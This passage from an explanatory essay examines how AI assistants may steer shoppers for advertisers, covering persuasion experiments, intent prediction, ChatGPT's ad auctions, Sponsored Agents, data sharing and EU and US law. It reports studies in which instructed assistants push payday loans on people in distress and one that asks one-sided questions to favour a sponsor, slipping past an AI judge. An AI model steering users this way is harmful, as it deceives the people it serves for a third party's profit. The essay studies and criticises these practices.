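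In another test by Maier and colleagues, a user in financial distress asks for help, and the assistant's instructions tell it to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans. The two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the open-weight models in 958 of 1,000. The researchers make an exception for harmful products like these, arguing that comparison tables won't help because people in distress are in no position to shop around. That may be right, but they tried their prompts only in the flight test, and a request to list every alternative to borrowing might have worked.

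### Asking the right question

An assistant can also steer users without making a dishonest recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives the example of two pairs of headphones. Pair A is much better on one quality, pair B is much more comfortable, and their batteries are equally good. The assistant, sponsored by the maker of B, asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" and leaves out the quality on which A is better.

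A shopper who cares most about the feature on which A is better, but slightly more about comfort than batteries, will truthfully answer "comfort". The assistant then recommends B, which is the right choice given what it was able to learn but the wrong pair for her.

Li tested this with simulated shoppers whose preferences he had fixed in advance. One AI model asked the question, and a separate step that had no information about the sponsor made the recommendation. That step chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases after a neutral question, and in 70% after a question designed to hide the rival's main strength. The entire 30-point increase came from shoppers who would have been better off with the rival. An AI judge checked 20 of the rigged conversations and flagged the questions as one-sided, but it rated every recommendation as consistent with the evidence, so an auditor who read only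 the recommendations would have found nothing wrong.

When Li told the questioner that the platform would benefit from one product but asked it to remain helpful, nothing changed. A mild incentive swayed the flight assistants but not this one, and it's hard to say why because both the models and the tasks differed. Li's cases are very artificial, with two products, three qualities and no people. They show that the trick is possible, and it probably fits best in Qiu and Mei's third tier, since the assistant controls the path to the recommendation.

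### How well can a model read a customer?

None of these experiments required predicting what anyone would soon want. Chaudhary and Penn also expect models to infer and predict intentions, and the evidence that they can do so depends on what the model has to infer.

Models are good at recognizing intent that people more or less express. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) trained small language models on 19,178 real marketing dialogues, which experts had graded on a scale from insulting to clearly ready to buy. The small models matched the experts' grades about 93% of the time. GPT-4o, a far larger model without that training, matched them 69.6% of the time in Chinese. A company with many transcripts could therefore build a cheap model that accurately grades buying intent in sales conversations. However, the experts graded how keen people sounded, and their grades don't show who bought anything.

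Predicting behaviour is harder. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 predicted an online shopper's exact next action 25.69% of the time, against 11.78% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. The test included only 15 shoppers, but an exact match is a demanding standard and the improvement is large. *DRACULA* (2026) tested whether models could predict which actions users wanted a research assistant to take. At first the models did little better than chance, and the user's own history helped most. *Before You Say It* (Samaradivakara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that long records of a person's everyday conversations make it possible to predict their verbal behaviour. This supports Chaudhary and Penn on one important point, that an assistant that remembers its user for months has something a search engine lacks.

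Models can also greatly overestimate how often people act on an interest. In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026), researchers had a model simulate internet users looking at advertisements. Without a reminder in the prompt that people mostly ignore banners, the model predicted at least 910,634 clicks where real users had made 3,578. An advertiser who bought predicted intentions based on that forecast would have paid for about 250 clicks for every one that happened.

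### The sceptics' case

There is good reason to doubt that chatbots can manipulate people at will, because most persuasion techniques have small effects when researchers test them properly. Flattery reliably makes people like the flatterer but is much less reliable at getting them to do what the flatterer wants. Salespeople sometimes open with an outrageous request so that the next one seems modest. A 2012 meta-analysis by Feeley and colleagues found that this gets more people to agree to the second request but has no significant effect on whether they follow through. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy famous for its psychological profiles of voters, admitted that it hadn't used the profiles in Donald Trump's presidential campaign. On this view, a single conversation rarely changes anyone's mind, and the greater danger is that people come to depend on a chatbot over months.

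*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) partly answers this. It reports four preregistered experiments in which people exchanged messages with either an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which, and the AI persuaded them more. But the AI's effect could still be small, because humans find persuasion very hard. The e-book experiment is a stronger reply because it measured a choice and found a large effect.

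Still, the sceptics and Salvi and colleagues can both be right. Someone choosing between five unfamiliar novels hasn't made up their mind, so the assistant can steer the choice without having to change it. Much shopping is like that, but most voting isn't, which is another reason to be careful about extending the argument to elections.

Conversation alone also seems to do little. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People found the chatbot much more convincing than the human adviser. Yet they gave £25.80 on average after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and the differences were not significant. The researchers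 had given the chatbot no goal, and it mostly went along with what people already thought. When the same model made the choice itself, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. Like the e-book chat without persuasion, this suggests that steering comes from the instructions an assistant is given. It also means that users' trust in an assistant is a poor guide to whether it is influencing them.

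### Outside the laboratory

Field data are scarce. Iannelli and Ai (2026), in *From Prompt to Purchase*, linked volunteers' web browsing to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Among users who had shown no recent interest in a brand, 7.2% searched for it on Google in the week after an assistant recommended it, up from 2.9% in comparable earlier weeks. Visits to retailers' pages for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Competing brands that the assistant hadn't mentioned gained very little.

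These effects are far smaller than those in the e-book experiment, partly because Salvi and colleagues' participants had to choose something, while most people who ask about running watches don't buy one that week. As far as the data show, nobody had paid for the recommendations. The researchers couldn't see purchases or rule out that some users already had the brand in mind. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, a company that measures how brands fare in AI answers, and they do not disclose the size of their panel.

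The longest studies of lasting preferences don't involve selling. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots knew about the user from a survey or earlier sessions, while others started afresh each time. Personalization affected how people sought advice and shared information, but they came to see the chatbot as closer, more useful and more competent mainly through repeated use. This is weak evidence against the idea that an assistant's influence over people comes from detailed personal data.

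*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to Qiu and Mei's fourth tier. In two of its experiments, people spent five minutes telling either an AI or a stranger about an emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, against 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI only when the conversations were personal. The researchers hadn't asked ChatGPT to cause this shift, but a company that sells access to an assistant would have good reason to welcome it.

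## Selling: what AI companies offer advertisers, and what limits them

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. This may not be the market that Chaudhary and Penn forecast in 2024, because "selling intentions" can mean three different things.

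An AI company can sell advertisements that it matches to the conversation and shows beside the answer. It can sell influence over the answer itself, so that the assistant recommends a hotel because the hotel has paid. Or it can sell outsiders conversation transcripts or forecasts of what particular users will do.

Nearly everything companies openly offer advertisers is matched advertising. The table combines Qiu and Mei's survey of official company documents, as of May 2026, with OpenAI's announcements since then.

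| Assistant | What advertisers can buy | What the company matches ads to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below answers; in tests, ads during image generation and sponsored chats | The current conversation, plus past chats and memory if personalization is on |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below answers, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation | The whole conversation in that session |
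| Google's AI Overviews | Ads above, below and, in some markets, within the overview | The signals Google already uses for search ads |
| Meta AI | No documented place in the chat | Chats may inform ads elsewhere on Meta's platforms |
| Claude | Nothing | Nothing |

Meta uses intent signals from one product to target ads in another, so someone who asks Meta AI about hiking trails might later see ads for boots on Instagram. Anthropic, which makes Claude, promises not to show sponsored links beside conversations, let advertisers influence Claude's answers, or include product placements that users didn't ask for.

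### From a chat to an advertisement

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are chosen when someone asks ChatGPT, for example, what to do on Thursday evening. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find ads that might fit. A language model processes the chat and selects candidates. Further checks remove ads that break the rules, duplicate one another or have used up their budget. An auction picks the winner and sets the price, and another model writes a neutral introduction to the ad.

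OpenAI infers users' intent for advertising. Its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, lists "the context and intent of the current conversation" among the signals it uses. Advertisers can also supply "context hints", which describe conversations where their product might be relevant. A cinema, for example, could presumably ask to reach people who want to relax after work. OpenAI doesn't promise to follow these hints.

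It is less clear whether an ad would reach someone who sounds exhausted. OpenAI keeps ads away from health, mental health and politics, and *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company's guardrails also help keep them out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. OpenAI has to decide whether a conversation with someone who is tired is one of those contexts.

Ad wording is also becoming more personal. Choi Hyo-kyung (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24 that OpenAI was introducing a tool that adjusts an ad's text to fit the conversation. Microsoft's "ad voice", a line connecting an ad to the chat, resembles "that movie ticket we'd talked about" in Chaudhary and Penn's example. But both companies label the ad and put it below the answer, whereas in their example the assistant itself makes the offer.

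### What a better forecast is worth

OpenAI sells ChatGPT ads through what its guide calls a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", and suggests that advertisers start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. It doesn't publish the formula. In a simple version, relevance is the chance that the user will click, and the platform multiplies each bid by that chance to get a score. The highest score wins, and the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have won:

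price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's chance of a click

In an invented example, a cinema bids $2 per click and has a 5% chance of a click, while a restaurant bids $3 and has a 2% chance. Multiplying each bid by the chance of a click gives 10 cents for the cinema and 6 cents for the restaurant, so the cinema wins despite its lower bid. It pays $1.20 per click (6 cents ÷ 5%), so the platform expects to earn 6 cents per showing.

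| | Winner's score | Runner-up's score | Price per click | Platform expects per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema at 5%, restaurant at 2% | 10¢ | 6¢ | $1.20 | 6¢ |
| Better forecast puts the cinema at 8% | 16¢ | 6¢ | $0.75 | 6¢ |
| A rival cinema joins, bidding $2 at 7% | 16¢ | 14¢ | $1.75 | 14¢ |

The better forecast makes clicks cheaper for the cinema but doesn't raise the platform's expected revenue, which always equals the runner-up's score. The platform earns more only when that score rises too. If the platform learns that Anna wants to see one particular film, the cinema showing it pays less per click. The platform makes more money if it learns that she wants to see some film or other, because two cinemas then compete for her.

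Under such an auction, a platform that could influence its users would gain more by making them want to see a film than by praising one cinema, because interest in films generally raises both cinemas' scores. Qiu and Mei note that such framing is harder to detect than a plug for a product. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, but the incentive exists even if no advertiser asks for the steering.

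Forecasts can also raise revenue in other ways, such as by picking a better auction winner. Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, note that digital ad auctions tend to charge less when an ad is relevant to the user and more when the user is likely to buy. Both can happen because a higher chance of a click lowers the price per click, while a higher chance of a sale makes each click worth more, so advertisers bid more. Most ChatGPT campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so OpenAI has good reason to forecast both.

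Platforms without click records have a harder time pricing ads woven into AI answers. No public click data exist for such ads, and human raters disagree widely about which ones people would click. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes using simulated users to estimate "click-through intent". A language model scored each ad on features such as relevance, novelty and urgency, and a formula adjusted the result for 30 invented personalities. The researchers then trained a small model to reproduce these scores and based a pricing rule on its estimates.

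The small model's estimates correlated at 0.82 with the simulated scores for ads it hadn't seen, and it agreed with human preferences in 86% of comparisons between pairs of ads. Neither figure measures how often real people would click. The invented personalities made little difference to the scores, so "intent" here mostly measures how well an ad suits a question and barely reflects what a particular person is about to do. OpenAI doesn't need the simulation because it can learn from real clicks, which gives it an advantage over any newcomer.

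### Influence over the conversation

Qiu and Mei found no publicly documented system that auctions space inside an answer's text. Academics have designed several, including one in which advertisers bid on the choice of each token. Perplexity, an AI search service, may have come closest to selling such space with its sponsored follow-up questions, which let advertisers pay to suggest what the user might ask next. It has reportedly phased them out.

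In September 2026, OpenAI began testing another product that comes close, Sponsored Agents, with selected advertisers in the United States. A user who clicks on an ad can start a labelled conversation with an agent that the business sponsors (Schwartz, 2026, *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*). The user can tell the agent what matters to them, ask questions and follow a link to the company's website. OpenAI keeps this conversation separate from the original one and from ChatGPT's own answers.

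A sponsored agent is much like a salesperson in a shop the customer chose to enter. But the e-book experiment gives some reason for concern, because a chatbot instructed to sell remained very persuasive even when people saw labels and a warning. A sponsored agent also doesn't need to mention competitors' products. If people ask it all their remaining questions about a purchase, most of the advice they get will come from the seller, even though nobody has altered ChatGPT's answers.

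### Does anyone sell the data?

OpenAI says that it never sells users' data to advertisers and gives them only totals, such as views and clicks. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* makes one exception, which is that a business can read messages a user chooses to send it through an ad. MarTech's *OpenAI ad experiment could change what happens after the click* reported that the business agents OpenAI appeared to be testing could "capture leads", or collect the details of possible customers.

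A click can also tell an advertiser what a user has been discussing. A furniture shop could run one campaign with hints about expecting a baby and another with hints about moving house, and put a different fixed tag in each link, which OpenAI's guide allows. Anyone who arrives through the first link has probably been discussing a baby, though the shop can't be certain because OpenAI uses the hints only as guidance.

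Advertisers send OpenAI more data than they get back. They can install OpenAI's Pixel and Conversions API, which report when people later take an action such as buying the product. OpenAI can then learn which kinds of conversation lead to a sale. This is very close to Chaudhary and Penn's idea of connecting how people communicate with what they end up choosing, except that OpenAI keeps the forecast and sells advertisers access to the person.

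Keeping a forecast is also better business than selling it, because the company can charge for every ad instead of being paid once and giving the buyer something to resell. Google has earned more than $1.6 trillion from advertising since 2001, mainly by selling access to people rather than their search histories.

The arrangement could change as OpenAI brings in outside sellers. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reported that advertisers can now use the two ad-technology companies' software to set budgets and bid for unsold space in ChatGPT. If OpenAI sent those bidders details of the conversation, as websites send facts about their visitors in real-time bidding, it would be giving away intent signals, whatever it called the transaction. But under the reported deals, OpenAI's own system still controls the ads.

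### Keeping ads away from answers

OpenAI runs its ads on separate systems from the chat model and says that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter what ChatGPT tells people. By default, the chat model has no access to the ad below its answer. If the separation holds, advertisers cannot buy the kind of instructions that the assistants were given in the e-book and flight experiments.

But the separation does not prevent OpenAI from designing the chat model with advertising revenue in mind. Without involving any advertiser, it could train the model to keep people talking about things they might buy. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* asks how users could trust the answers of a model trained to earn advertising revenue. OpenAI replies, in effect, that it doesn't optimize for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

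Outsiders can only partly test whether advertising biases an assistant's answers. An auditor could ask the same questions many times on a free account with ads and a paid account without them, then compare the answers. This would reveal a bias that affects only the free account, but not one in a model that both accounts use.

The pressure on the separation will probably grow. In August, ChatGPT's ads were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar per weekly user. OpenAI's goal is $100 billion by 2030, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI may move much closer to that goal by selling more ads in more countries, but seeking a hundredfold increase would give any company reason to reconsider where it allows ads.

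### Ad-free rivals and open networks

People who dislike the ads in ChatGPT can switch to Claude, pay for a more expensive ChatGPT plan or, in some regions, keep a free account without ads in exchange for fewer messages and no image tools. So far the ads don't seem to have put many people off. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said users rarely dismissed the ads.

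Competition works best against practices that users can see. Users who find ads irritating can switch to another assistant, but they have no reason to switch if they don't notice theirs steering them away from a better hotel. A promise to carry no ads at all is therefore useful, because anyone can see when a company breaks the visible part of it by displaying ads. But companies can change their minds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling".

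How AI agents deal with one another may also limit steering. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) imagine that every consumer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent, and that the two can negotiate in ordinary language. They stress that agents may be able to talk to any other agent without being allowed to do so. In an "agentic walled garden", the company that supplies the assistant decides which businesses it can deal with, much as the owner of an app store decides which apps to admit. In an open "web of agents", any agent can deal with any other.

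Owners of walled gardens can keep out fraudsters and insure customers against an agent's mistakes, but they can also charge for admission. Qiu and Mei point out that if an agent searches only Expedia, the hotels on Booking.com disappear from the results, whereas a search engine might just rank them lower. Searls's personal agents would need the open model, while Sponsored Agents fit the closed one, at least for now, because people reach them by clicking on an ad inside ChatGPT.

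Openness wouldn't end paid influence. Agents would still need help choosing among millions of businesses, and Rothschild and colleagues think paid priority is "very likely" wherever a few companies dominate the market for that help. They expect attention to matter less and good customer feedback to matter more, in what they call a "preference economy". That would give companies another reason to collect people's reports of what they liked.

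Labels might also be less effective in that market. Qiu and Mei cite research in which AI shopping agents penalised products labelled "Sponsored" but favoured those that the platform had endorsed. If that pattern lasts, advertisers will want to pay for endorsements.

### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation since February 2025. Article 5 covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if a person makes a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that choice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, under the same harm requirement.

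An assistant that pushes payday loans on people in financial distress might well meet this test, but one that talks a shopper into slightly worse headphones almost certainly wouldn't, however manipulative its methods. The Act counts harm to a group, so a lawyer could argue that many small losses add up to significant harm, but that reading is far from certain. The preamble also says that common and legitimate advertising practices, if otherwise lawful, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

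EU consumer law covers smaller losses, because the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive sets no minimum. It forbids traders to mislead consumers in ways likely to change what an average consumer buys, and hiding a commercial purpose can count as misleading. It also bans search results that conceal payment for a higher ranking. So a secret payment for a recommendation would probably be illegal even if it cost the shopper only two euros.

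This is hard to catch. As Wu and Bao observe, a model's output varies with the prompt and from one run to the next, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a misleading answer, and a shopper who has lost two euros won't hire a lawyer over it. The skewed question about headphones is even harder to catch, because every sentence in that conversation may be true, and a regulator would have to argue that the assistant left out information the shopper needed.

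Data law limits the personal data that companies can use for advertising. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, Europeans can refuse to let a company use their personal data for direct marketing, and sensitive data, such as health data, has extra protection. OpenAI is not initially offering personalized ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, though it can still match ads to the current chat. The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using sensitive data to profile people for targeted ads. However, it defines platforms as services that spread users' content to the public, which does not fit a private chat well.

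The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act at the end of 2026 that would address manipulative design and unfair personalization, among other things. The act could cover steering that involves no false statement, such as skewed questions. The European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to any proposal, which usually takes years.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, which include misleading reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. A hidden paid recommendation would be an obvious target, and again the commission would not have to show a minimum loss. It can also act against unfair practices, but only if they cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The commission has long held that a small harm to many people can be substantial.

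American law is weakest where the company has disclosed the sponsorship or where no outsider has paid. It doesn't limit how persuasive a clearly labelled agent can be, as long as the agent's claims are true, and a company that nudges users towards its own products may not have deceived anyone. Qiu and Mei doubt that either the commission's guidelines or the Digital Services Act covers influence that builds up over months, which could change the desires people want to have.

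### Should governments step in?

In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI companies are following search engines and social media into a business that profits from manipulating its users. They want Congress to give Americans rights over their personal data and to create an agency that enforces those rights. They also want governments to require disclosure of paid endorsements, ban ads for dangerous products such as cigarettes, and fund "public AI", models that public agencies build and offer to everyone.

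The critics' best evidence is the history of Google, whose search results they think now serve the company better than they serve its users. Their evidence on persuasion is more modest, since the analysis of 121 trials they cite found AI only about as persuasive as people. Their example of an assistant that recommends an airline for a kickback describes a product that the big companies say they don't sell. But rules are easier to write before an industry depends on the practices they forbid, and a ban on secret payments would have little effect on a company that keeps its promises.

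The labels had little effect in the e-book experiment, so disclosure will not be enough. Data rights would help more against personalized ads than against ads based only on the current chat. Public AI would remove the advertiser, though users would then have to trust the government that runs it.

One argument against restricting matched offers is that ads let people use a better assistant than they could otherwise afford. OpenAI presents ads mainly as a way to fund free access. Ads can also be useful in themselves. Qiu and Mei accept that people with limited time may benefit when a system brings up relevant products. A small firm with exactly what someone needs may have no other way to reach them. Anna, who wanted to see the film and asked for a reminder, would lose something if a regulator banned the offer.

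Most of the evidence that ads help users comes from the advertisers' side. OpenAI reported in October that 67% of the extra purchases that ChatGPT ads produced for Dose, a wellness brand, came from new customers. These customers may have found something they love or abandoned a better product. Either way, the ads steered them, though openly and with a label.

OpenAI is also exploring experiments that compare different regions, which would show advertisers how much the ads changed what people bought. Finding out whether buyers benefited would also require data on what people in each region paid, how much they returned, and whether they were glad of their purchases a few months later.
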